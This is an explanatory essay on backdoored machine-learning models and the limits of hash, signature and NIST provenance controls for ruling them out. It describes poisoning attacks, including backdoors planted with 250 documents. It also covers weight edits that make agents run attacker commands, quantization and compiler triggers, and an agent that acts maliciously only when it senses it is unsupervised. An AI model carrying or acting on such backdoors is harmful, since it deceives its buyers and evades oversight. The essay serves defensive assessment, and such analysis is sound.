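# Why provenance and integrity controls cannot certify that a trained model has no backdoor

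## What is a backdoor in a trained model, and what would certifying its absence require?

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker has planted in a machine-learning model and that stays dormant until a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. On all other inputs the model works as its buyer expects, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. Backdoors entered the research literature in 2017 with BadNets, an attack published by Gu and colleagues in which a small patch added to an image made a classifier give an answer the attacker had chosen. In 2020 IARPA, which funds advanced research for the US intelligence services, opened a programme called TrojAI to detect backdoors.

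Software buyers can check where a product came from (provenance controls) and whether anyone has altered it since, usually with a digital signature (integrity controls). These controls apply to files and records, but a backdoor is part of what the model has learned. Whether anything can rule out a backdoor depends on how a model acquires its behaviour.

### From data to weights

A vendor might offer a classifier for military use that identifies the vehicle in a photograph as a tank, armoured carrier, supply truck or civilian car. Nobody wrote a rule for what a tank looks like. The program receives the photograph as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. It multiplies these numbers by others, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple function (such as one that turns negative values into zero) and repeats this through many layers until it has one score per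 vehicle type. It then picks the type with the highest score. The multipliers are called weights, and even a modest model has millions.

Weights start out random, so the model's first scores are meaningless. For each small batch of labelled photographs, the training program computes the loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the correct labels. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. After enough rounds, the weights define a function that approximates the patterns in the training data, as *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes it. The model can learn any pattern that lowers the loss, including one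 that somebody slipped in, because nothing in the procedure separates it from the patterns the trainer wanted.

A reviewer can search ordinary source code for a line that tests for a secret password, but a network has no such line. Its behaviour comes from millions of multiplications acting together, and a single weight has no meaning by itself. There is also no standard correct set of weights to compare against. When Reese and colleagues trained models from different random starting points, the internal weights came out significantly different. They tested models with up to 9 billion weights. The order of the units inside a layer is also arbitrary, so two networks can compute the same thing with weights that look different. Researchers can trace some behaviours through a network and collect statistics on its weights, but nobody can work out everything a network will do by inspecting its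 weights.

### Trigger and attack success rate

Suppose an attacker wants the vehicle classifier to report "civilian car" for any vehicle that bears a certain painted mark. The classifier would then report a tank with the mark as a civilian car, but still identify the same tank correctly without it. This example is invented, but *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes a close parallel, a traffic-sign classifier whose training set contains just a few extra stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign". Planting behaviour in a model by tampering with its training data is called poisoning.

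Such an attack is judged by the model's clean accuracy, which is the share of ordinary inputs it gets right, and by the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fires. A competent attacker leaves clean accuracy about where it was. Evaluators can measure the attack success rate only if they already know the trigger. For example, if they photographed 200 marked vehicles and the classifier misread 190 of them, the rate would be 95%.

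The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires a *trojan*'s trigger to be rare in normal operation, which matters a great deal for testing. A common trigger would spoil the model's everyday performance and make users suspicious. But a rare trigger need not be strange. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) cites work by Wenger and colleagues, who used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. The TrojAI evaluators planted a backdoor in a simulated wheeled robot, triggered by how other objects moved around it, for instance by flanking or tailing it. Grimes and colleagues, whose work Reese and colleagues also summarise, tied a language model's backdoor to a whole topic, with no fixed wording.

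### Four routes of entry

The example so far plants the backdoor through the training data, the most common route in the research literature. In crude poisoning the attacker also supplies false labels, as with the stop signs. Clean-label poisoning keeps the labels correct, which usually takes more poisoned examples but gives a reviewer less to notice. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and NIST notes that attackers may be able to buy some of the domains behind them and replace the content. Reese and colleagues think modern datasets are so large that almost certainly nobody can validate every sample, which means a model built entirely in-house could carry a backdoor too.

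An attacker who controls the training code or randomness can tamper with a model without changing its data. The code determines what training rewards. In several TrojAI test sets, the evaluators deliberately reversed the reward whenever a trigger was in view, so that a simulated agent that normally avoided lava would steer into it. Training also draws many random numbers, for the starting weights and for techniques such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. NIST describes an attack in which an adversary manipulates the dropout draws to lower the model's performance on chosen classes. That attack needs no trigger, so it isn't strictly a backdoor, but it shows that attackers can exploit the random draws. Randomness also makes checking harder, because a verifier has to decide whether a run that came out differently was tampered with or differed only by chance.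 The code defines the network's structure as well, and attackers can hide behaviour there, although a buyer has a fair chance of catching this by comparing the structure with published designs.

An attacker who can reach the finished weights can skip training. Researchers first developed methods for editing a language model's weights directly in order to correct single facts. Li and colleagues adapted one of these methods to plant backdoors in two language models, of 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights, using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. Reese and colleagues report a negligible drop in clean performance and attack success rates often close to 100%. A variant that takes less effort relies on the buyer's carelessness. The attacker downloads a popular open model, retrains it slightly and uploads the result under a similar name.

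Conversion for deployment comes last and is the easiest to overlook, because the model has by then passed its tests. The vehicle classifier may have to run on a small computer aboard a drone, so an engineer quantizes it, rounding each weight from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Rounding changes every weight a little, and an attacker can prepare the original model so that these changes add up to a backdoor. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) replicates such an attack, devised by Hong and colleagues, on a standard set of small images. At full precision, an ordinary backdoored model and the prepared one both had a clean accuracy of about 83%. The ordinary backdoor already fired on 94.9% of triggered images at that precision, whereas the prepared model became vulnerable only once its weights had fewer bits. At 8 bits, the attack success rate was above 90%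 for both.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to a case much like the vehicle classifier. The attacker publishes a model tuned for military or analytical tasks, the buyer vets it at full precision, and the malicious behaviour begins when the buyer compresses it on its own hardware. An insider at a vendor or integrator would know which conversion method the buyer uses, while an outsider can only target the common defaults. According to *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), quantizing a language model can be enough to set off harmful behaviour, with no special pattern in the input. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) presents an attack that interferes with the rounding itself, so a compromised tool can put a backdoor into the converted copy of a clean model. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) notes that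 the overwhelming majority of evaluations of published defences assume full-precision models, which leaves this route untested.

All of this is laboratory work. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently appearing in the wild, and their trials of TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. They warn against taking comfort from that. The warning is reasonable, because the detectors are imperfect and a dormant backdoor causes no visible problem that would prompt anyone to look for it.

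### What a certificate would assert

Before a US federal agency runs a system, a senior agency official, the authorizing official, must weigh the evidence on the system's security and formally accept the risk of running it. This decision is called an authority to operate.

If the vehicle classifier reached this official with a certificate reading "free of backdoors", the certificate would literally mean that for every input x the model can accept, the output f(x) is not hostile. This is hard to certify because there are so many possible inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible photographs has more than 362,000 digits.

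Read literally, the definition would also fail almost any image classifier, including ones nobody has tampered with. NIST says that adversarial examples, which are inputs altered after training to force an error, are widespread across kinds of model. From the outside they behave very much like triggered inputs, so the TrojAI evaluators had to make their test models as resistant to them as they reasonably could to keep detectors from confusing the two. The narrower claim that nobody planted anything concerns the model's past, which may have left no trace in the model. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. For an official, the literal reading is probably still more useful, since a weakness that an enemy can exploit at will is dangerous however it got there.

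Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has some property for all inputs in a given region, which is the kind of statement certification needs. NIST finds that its use on neural networks is limited by poor scalability, heavy computation and the kinds of arithmetic it supports. The proofs also typically cover small changes around a known input, and a trigger such as a painted mark can change a photograph by far more than that. A proof would also need a mathematical definition of "hostile".

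### What testing supports

Testing supports a weaker claim, an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose evaluators draw n photographs independently from some pool and the classifier produces no hostile misreading on any of them. If its true failure rate on that pool were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So with 95% confidence, the failure rate on that pool is at most about 3/n. For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is about 3 in 10,000.

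That result holds only for the pool the photographs came from. If no vehicle in the pool carries the mark, the classifier can misread every marked vehicle and still pass every test drawn from that pool. If the mark appeared by accident in one photograph per million, evaluators would need about three million photographs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The same bound works well for engines and bearings, which fail by chance at a rate that will probably stay the same. But an enemy chooses which vehicles to paint with the mark and when, and for those vehicles the relevant figure jumps from 3/n to the attack success rate. Spare copies of the classifier don't help, because they all misread the same vehicle at the same moment. More realistic tests may help less than one would hope. Reese and colleagues describe a proof-of-concept agent whose malicious action depended on signs that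 no human was supervising it, a condition that a test may never meet.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible ten-token triggers. Testing a billion of them every second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years, so a tester cannot try them all. A defender who has the weights may still find the trigger, because the weights allow a far more efficient search than guessing and many backdoors also fire on inputs that only approximately match it. Experiments can measure how well such searches work, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that the model has no backdoor.

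### Detecting, finding, removing, proving

Claims about "dealing with" backdoors often conflate four goals that need different evidence. One is detection, which judges whether a model looks like ones that have been tampered with. A detector can be right about this without identifying the trigger. It can also be wrong, and according to Reese and colleagues, false negatives are always possible.

Finding the trigger is much more useful. Someone who recovers the mark can photograph a marked tank, confirm that the classifier fails, and warn the units that depend on the classifier. But a model may have several backdoors, so finding one trigger doesn't rule out others. NIST adds that methods for reconstructing triggers generally assume a fixed pattern. A trigger can also be a formation of vehicles or a topic of conversation, neither of which is a fixed pattern.

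Removal changes the model so that the backdoor stops working. It does not strictly require knowing that there was one, so an agency could apply it to every model it buys. But it reduces accuracy somewhat each time, with no benefit if the model was clean, and if the model did have a backdoor, the attempt may only make it activate less often.

The certificate must prove that there is no backdoor, and achieving the other goals doesn't prove this. The nearest thing in the literature is a family of certified defences against poisoning. In one design, the trainer splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote, so that a limited number of bad examples can change only a limited number of votes. This guarantee covers the training data but none of the other routes for inserting a backdoor, and only the party that ran the training can supply it. The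 buyer of a finished vehicle classifier would have to trust the vendor's account of the training or ask for a record of it.

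## What do provenance and integrity controls attest about a model?

The training record a buyer could ask for would consist largely of hashes and digital signatures. A hash function condenses a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single bit of the file produces an entirely different string. With a current standard such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a hash. So if a buyer computes the hash of a weights file and it matches the one the vendor published, the buyer and vendor have identical files. A digital signature also links the file to a signer. The vendor uses a secret key to compute the signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.

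An integrity check establishes that H(w_now) = H(w_ref), where H is the hash function, w_now is the current weights, and w_ref is the weights at a reference moment, usually the day the vendor signed them. A certificate that the model has no backdoor would have to cover its output f(x) for every input x. If the model was clean when the vendor signed it, the check shows that it is still clean, but someone has to determine by other means whether it was clean then.

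### What each control proves

US federal agencies select their security controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. Several of these controls apply to model files, and each proves a specific fact.

| Control | What it proves when it works | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| SI-7, integrity of software, firmware and information | The file is identical to the one whose reference hash somebody recorded | That the file was sound at that moment |
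| CM-14, signed components | The holder of a key that the agency approves signed this file | The signer's judgement and the safekeeping of the key |
| SR-4, provenance | A documented history exists of where the model came from, who held it and who changed it | That the authors of the record were honest and noticed what mattered |
| SR-11, component authenticity | The model is the supplier's own product and no counterfeit | The supplier |
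| SR-3 and SR-6, supply-chain processes and supplier reviews | The supplier followed certain practices when the agency looked | That these practices would have stopped the attack |
| CM-3, configuration change control | Somebody with authority approved each recorded change | The approver's ability to foresee what a change does to the model |

Nothing in the middle column concerns behaviour. SI-7 covers "information", which clearly includes a weights file, but CM-14 covers software and firmware components, so an agency that wants its systems to refuse unsigned weights has to decide that weights count as a component.

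SR-4 goes furthest, because under an optional extension the agency validates what a component consists of. For software that means a list of libraries, and for a model it would mean a list of datasets, training programs and any earlier model the vendor started from. Such a list helps a reviewer decide where to look, but it doesn't describe the model's behaviour.

The controls fare differently against the four routes of entry:

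| Route of entry | Controls that bear on it | What they close | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | SR-4 and SI-7, applied to each dataset | Swapping or altering data after the first hash | Poison already present at the first hash |
| Training code and randomness | CM-3, CM-14 and SI-7, applied to the code | Running code that nobody approved | Approved code with a hostile effect; random draws that nobody recorded |
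| Direct edits to the weights | SI-7 and CM-14, applied to the weights file | Any edit after signing | Edits before signing, by an insider or an earlier supplier |
| Conversion for deployment | SR-4 record of the tool and its settings; a new hash and signature | A counterfeit tool; swapping the converted file | Behaviour that a genuine tool brings out of weights prepared for it |

### A classifier with perfect paperwork

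Suppose the vendor of the vehicle classifier does everything right. It buys 400,000 labelled photographs from a subcontractor and hashes each one on the day it arrives. But before the delivery, someone at the subcontractor had secretly added a few hundred photographs of marked military vehicles labelled "civilian car".

From then on custody is flawless. Before training, the vendor confirms that all 400,000 hashes still match. Two engineers approve and sign the training code. Training takes place in a locked facility, and a log records each step. The vendor signs the finished weights within seconds, the agency checks the signature at installation, and the system checks the weights' hash again every night. The classifier identifies vehicles very well, but it reports a tank with the mark as a civilian car.

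Every statement in the first table is true of this model. Because the controls guarantee that nobody tampered with the data or the code, they also guarantee that the model learned the poison as intended. A reviewer might not have noticed the photographs either, since researchers have planted backdoors in language models with as few as 250 documents.

The vendor could compute the first hash earlier, for instance by having the camera sign each photograph as it takes it. This shortens the period in which somebody can swap pictures unnoticed. But a person still has to choose and label the photographs, and a signature on a label is valid whether or not the label is correct.

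If someone discovers the poisoned data, the provenance record shows which subcontractor delivered it and which other models were trained on the same files. Without the record, the agency might never find those models. But this helps after the damage is done, and an official deciding whether to field the classifier needs assurance beforehand.

### What NIST proposes for AI systems

Since 2025, NIST has been developing "overlays" for AI, which are selections of controls from its SP 800-53 catalogue with instructions for a particular kind of system. In October 2026 it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, because an executive order had told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists training data and model weights among the components that the overlays address.

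The most detailed text is an annotated outline that NIST (2026) released in January for predictive AI, a category that includes classifiers. It develops eleven controls in some detail and names nearly fifty more as candidates. The candidates include SI-7, SR-4, SR-11 and an extension of SI-7 that requires an automated response when a check fails. The outline doesn't explain how to apply any of these four to a dataset or a weights file. CM-14 is not listed, although NIST stresses that the list is incomplete. The outline also assumes that an agency has already implemented NIST's standard set of controls for systems of moderate impact, which includes SI-7 but not SR-4 or CM-14.

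Some of the developed controls come closer to addressing backdoors. CM-2 requires a baseline configuration, which NIST wants to include model architectures, machine-learning libraries and the data pipeline set-up. CM-4 requires an analysis before any change, and NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. NIST also says that developers should set quality metrics for a model, which may include acceptable levels of trust in the training data, and should not deploy a model that misses them. It adds that monitoring tools should identify attempts to poison the model.

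Those last two provisions do address what a model learns, but the outline gives no method for either. It's hard to see what the metric would be, since an agency can't set a maximum attack success rate for a trigger it doesn't know. The outline also marks each developed control with codes from NIST's taxonomy of attacks. These include codes for targeted poisoning and supply chain tampering, but not the taxonomy's codes for backdoor poisoning.

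NIST planned to publish its first drafts for comment by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027, but on 20 October 2026 its project page still listed the January outline as the newest document on the controls. The volume on AI developers may matter most for backdoors, because developers choose the data. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the mapping of controls to developers' practices is still pending. The same page describes SP 800-53 as a foundation for managing AI risk with methods like those for any other software. This is right for files and access rights, which most attacks on AI systems probably go through, but much less convincing for learned behaviour.

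### Edits made after signing

Integrity controls almost completely close one route to a backdoor, which is altering a finished model. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind, called Lazarus, that changes fewer than ten neurons (the small units inside a network) and requires no retraining. It targets agents, language models that can run commands on a user's computer. In a model with 8 billion weights, altering seven neurons made the agent issue the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of the triggered tests and in none of the untriggered ones.

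The paper describes two larger models as equally vulnerable, which overstates the result for at least one of them. In the 27-billion-weight model, the rate was 51% with an edit fitted on 23 examples and 83.7% with one fitted on about 2,400. The edited model's scores on standard tests stayed close to the original's. An AI coding agent found the core idea on its own in February 2026, so attackers may not need much expertise to find similar ones. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft has seen no attacker use the technique.

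A hash check can stop this attack even if the defender doesn't know how it works. If the vendor signed the weights before the attacker reached them, the altered file has a different hash, and a system that enforces CM-14 will not install it. Searching for the edit without a reference copy is far less reliable. Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build a detector, which flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of clean ones. An agency that screened 1,000 models, ten of them edited this way, could expect to catch nine and raise about 96 false alarms.

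The protection depends on the reference being clean. The attacker needs write access to the weights, and Help Net Security lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as ways to get it. An insider with this access can backdoor the model before the signing ceremony, and the signature on it will still be valid.

Many buyers also start from a modified copy of a public model, whose hash differs from the original's for legitimate reasons. Zeng and colleagues recommend that these buyers compare the weights with those of the declared original, because further training changes many weights slightly, whereas their own edits change a few weights a lot. An attacker who knows of this comparison would presumably try to spread the changes across many weights. The comparison also shows only what changed since the original, which may already have had a backdoor. Dimitris Papailiopoulos,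 one of the Microsoft researchers, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

### Conversion produces a different model

A signature covers one exact file, but the agency often runs a converted version. Quantizing a model changes nearly all its weights, and a compiler, which turns the model into a program for particular hardware, rearranges the calculations. Because the vendor's signature no longer matches, whoever converted the model signs the new file. That signature and the provenance record can establish who converted the model and with which tool, but not that the result behaves like the original.

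Rounding sends many different numbers to the same value, so a vast number of full-precision models share a single rounded version but can behave differently from one another. The quantization attacks described earlier exploit this. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* tested one on two models translating English battlefield messages into Ukrainian. At full precision, neither model swapped friend and foe. After conversion to 8 or 4 bits, they swapped 56% to 85% of the relevant terms, so that an enemy unit in the original became an allied one in the translation.

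The figures come from single runs on synthetic messages, with models of just over a billion weights, so they show that the attack is possible but reveal little about how well it would work in the field. The attack also reduced translation quality somewhat, which a strict buyer might notice. An agency can make the attack harder for an outsider by using a conversion method that the attacker didn't expect. In one model, an attack tuned to one 8-bit method swapped 86% of the terms under that method but only about 6% under three 4-bit methods. In the other model, the attack still swapped 46% under one of the 4-bit methods.

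Testing the converted file as well as the original would have exposed the behaviour in every one of these experiments, because the conversion itself was the trigger and the compressed models made their swaps on ordinary messages. Such testing is worthwhile and easy to do, but it can miss other attacks. In some, like that of Hong and colleagues in *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), the converted model misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger, so an agency that tested it on ordinary photographs would see nothing wrong. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes a model that becomes backdoored when its buyer converts it with standard toolkits at their default settings, so the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the tool.

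Compiling a model can also change its outputs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and compilers reorder sums to save time. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) first measured this effect on ordinary models. The outputs always differed after compilation, by about a millionth at most, but the predicted labels agreed on all 100 random inputs they tried per model. They then prepared models in which a trigger makes this tiny difference change the answer.

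In tests of six models and three official, unmodified compilers, the trigger worked no better than chance before compilation and every time afterwards. Four detectors found nothing wrong with the uncompiled models, and on clean inputs the compiled and uncompiled versions always agreed. A complete and accurate provenance record of such a model would list a reputable compiler and normal settings.

Chen and colleagues also searched 100 of the most popular models on the public repository Hugging Face. In 31 of them, they could construct a trigger that made compilation change the model's answer, though nobody had planted one. They started from inputs on which the model was nearly undecided, so this is much weaker evidence of danger than the planted cases. But it shows that a compiled model can behave differently from the signed original without any attacker.

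### Proving that training ran as declared

The controls described so far rely on the vendor's claim that the listed data and code produced the signed weights. An attestation records this claim as a signed statement that a stated process ran on stated inputs. Several research groups have tried to replace the claim with a proof. If the proof succeeds, the buyer knows that w = Train(D, c, s), where w is the signed weights, D the declared data, c the code and s the random seed from which the program derives all its random draws.

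In *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021), the trainer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. A verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and checks that the result is close enough to the saved weights, since different chips round differently. The paper demonstrates the method on small image classifiers, mainly as a way to settle who owns a model. Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed how to forge such records with less computation than honest training requires.

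Sampling can also miss a backdoor. If an attacker tampered with one interval out of 1,000 and the verifier repeats 50 chosen at random, the chance of catching the attack is 5%.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a protocol called proof-of-training-data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The trainer commits in advance to the data, the code and the saved copies of the model. The protocol also restricts how the trainer may choose the random starting weights, because an attacker who picks the random values can use them to hide a backdoor.

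A verifier can avoid repeating the whole training run by using the fact that a language model predicts a text unusually well shortly after training on it. If the loss on the declared data doesn't fall when it should, the trainer probably used other data. In experiments on small language models, including a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, this test caught the forgeries known from earlier work. It is good at detecting that a large block of data is missing or extra, but a few hundred added documents could easily go unnoticed unless the verifier repeats the part of training that included them.

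If different chips could be made to produce identical results, repeating the whole run and comparing hashes would remove both the tolerance and the sampling. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* by calculating at higher precision than necessary and recording how to round borderline values. Three types of Nvidia chip then produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a GPT-2 model with 117 million.

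Full replay costs at least as much as the original training, which rules it out for buyers of the largest language models. An agency that can afford it for something like the vehicle classifier should probably retrain the model itself, though it would still need the vendor's data.

Hardware attestation provides evidence about a training run without repeating it. Some processors have a protected mode in which the chip hashes the code and data it loads and signs the result with a key its manufacturer built in. Nvidia has offered such a mode for AI chips since the H100 generation. Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model queries on an H100, although queries are a lighter test than a training run across thousands of linked chips.

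Hardware attestation is supposed to let a buyer trust the chip instead of the vendor's word. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted signing keys from protected processors using inexpensive equipment attached to the memory. The attack requires physical access to the machine, but a vendor that trains in its own data centre has that access.

Zero-knowledge proofs are cryptographic proofs that a calculation was correct, and they require neither trusted chips nor repeating the calculation. They reveal nothing else about it, so the vendor can keep both data and weights secret. Producing them takes a lot of computation. With the system Kaizen, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a classifier with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 104 days, although the buyer could then check the proof in a fraction of a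 second. Sun and colleagues' zkDL takes under a second per step for a network of the same size, but it proves each step separately.

Secrecy has a drawback as well as a benefit here, because a buyer who cannot see the data cannot look for poison in it. Even a proof that reveals the data does not establish that the data is clean. The perfect-custody classifier would pass all five methods, since its vendor did train it on the declared photographs with the declared code.

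The methods do rule out undeclared code and, unlike the hash alone, secret edits made before signing. The agency is left with a declared dataset, code and seed, which it can at least examine.

### The comparison with ordinary software

Ken Thompson described a version of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler with two hidden alterations. It inserted a backdoor whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords, and it inserted both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Thompson could then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source code. Every later version would still contain the alterations, but reviewing all the source code would not reveal them.

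David Wheeler published a countermeasure in 2005. A checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source code again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit for bit. Any hidden addition shows up as a difference. Reproducible builds extend the idea to other software. Several parties independently compile the same source code and confirm that they get identical files.

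Deterministic replay is the equivalent of a reproducible build for models. A reproducible build is valuable because people can read the source code and know that what they learn applies to the compiled program. The "source" of the vehicle classifier, however, is 400,000 photographs and a training program. Someone who examined all of it would still not know how the model would classify a given vehicle, and replay would reproduce any backdoor caused by poisoned data.

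Formal verification shows the same difference. In 2009 Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The vehicle classifier has no such specification to verify it against.

No accreditation certifies ordinary software as free of backdoors either, and agencies still run it. In 2020 it emerged that attackers had inserted a backdoor into SolarWinds' network management software while the company was building it. SolarWinds signed the update, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. In 2024 a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool on many Linux systems, turned out to have planted a backdoor in official releases. An engineer found it because logins took half a second longer than usual. Signatures and provenance records were in order in both cases.

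The two situations differ in what a defender can do next. Once someone noticed these backdoors, analysts could take the malicious code apart, work out what activated it and what it did, search other computers for it and supply a clean version. Scanners can also detect malicious code because it is a set of instructions that a program can recognise. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends scanning model files for malware as a first line of defence, but treats learned backdoors as a subtler problem. If the agency discovered that its vehicle classifier had been trained on poisoned photographs, it would still need experiments to find out what the model had learned, and probably a new model.

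Signed models differ from signed software only in degree. Nobody has read all of the tens of millions of lines in a modern operating system, and Thompson's backdoor was not in the source code. So the lack of a certificate that a model has no backdoor is not in itself a reason to reject it. But a signature on reviewed software is backed by what the reviewers learned about its behaviour, whereas a signature on a model is backed, at most, by the results of the vendor's tests.

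## How much tampered data does it take to plant a backdoor?

A vendor can inspect its training data as well as sign its model, but the less poisoned data an attacker needs, the harder it is to find. Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% of a language model's pretraining corpus in 2024 (pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text, mostly from the public web). On that assumption, large models looked fairly safe, because 0.1% of a 260-billion-token corpus is 260 million tokens, which few attackers could insert unnoticed.

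### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient. That came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

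They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models. The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger. They chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests shows up only after post-training has taught the model to refuse them.

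To score an attack, the researchers gave the model the openings of 300 unseen documents, with and without the trigger, and computed the perplexity of its continuations. The perplexity of n tokens is exp(−(1/n)·Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the text before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Random text has a higher perplexity than fluent text. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

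With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it worked on every model, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. In Anthropic's charts, the final increase was about 240 for the 600-million-weight model and 400 to 500 for the two largest, so if anything the attack affected the smallest model least. Without the trigger, all the models wrote normally. They learned the behaviour after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, however much clean text they had trained on in between.

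The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.007% of the smallest corpus, 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens normally used for the smallest model, and 0.00016% of the largest corpus, or about one token in 620,000. The attack still worked when the share fell by a factor of more than 40, plausibly because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn what follows the trigger. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples.

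The researchers checked the result with a different behaviour, a switch from English to German, in an existing open model with 6.9 billion weights. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again tracked the number of poisoned examples. But the number needed can vary, because poison packed densely into batches worked less efficiently than poison spread thinly. In one variant, the model learned the switch from four training batches made up entirely of poison, or about 4,000 examples at 1,024 per batch.

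Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The attack success rate fell from nearly 100% over at least 1,700 additional steps, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues had only three mixtures to compare, so they drew no rule from this. A short round of counter-training on German questions answered in English brought the rate close to zero, but a defender who doesn't know the planted behaviour can't target it this directly. Souly and colleagues ran neither test on the models poisoned with 250 gibberish documents.

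In fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In each case, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate (ASR) above 80%. The researchers fitted the formula ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β) to these runs, where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, reaching the same ASR with 100,000 examples instead of 1,000 takes only about five more poisoned examples. They warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well, so this one describes these runs and is not a general law.

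### Why a count matters more to an auditor than a percentage

An auditor who reads documents at random needs to read about three divided by the poisoned share to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, by the same reasoning that gave the 3/n bound for testing. If attackers needed to poison one document in a thousand, the auditor would have to read about 3,000 documents whatever the size of the corpus. If attackers need a fixed number, 250, the number of documents the auditor has to read grows in proportion to the corpus. The table assumes an average of 1,000 tokens per document.

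| Corpus | Documents | Sample needed if 0.1% are poisoned | Sample needed if 250 are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 12 million | 3,000 | 144,000 |
| 260 billion tokens | 260 million | 3,000 | 3.1 million |
| 15 trillion tokens | 15 billion | 3,000 | 180 million |

The last row is for a corpus about the size of the one Meta reported for Llama 3.1. It assumes that 250 documents would still be enough at that size, which nobody has shown.

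A percentage is also a misleading acceptance criterion. To meet the levels of trust in training data that NIST's outline mentions, a vendor might promise that 99.99% of its tokens come from verified sources. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, the other 0.01% is 26 million tokens, about 60 times as much text as the 250 documents.

An auditor can run an automated filter over all the training data. If the filter removes 90% of the poisoned documents, the attacker must place 2,500 to get 250 through, and at 99% the attacker must place 25,000. This is a real obstacle, and gibberish is easy to filter. But nobody can measure what share of the poison a filter catches without knowing what the poison looks like.

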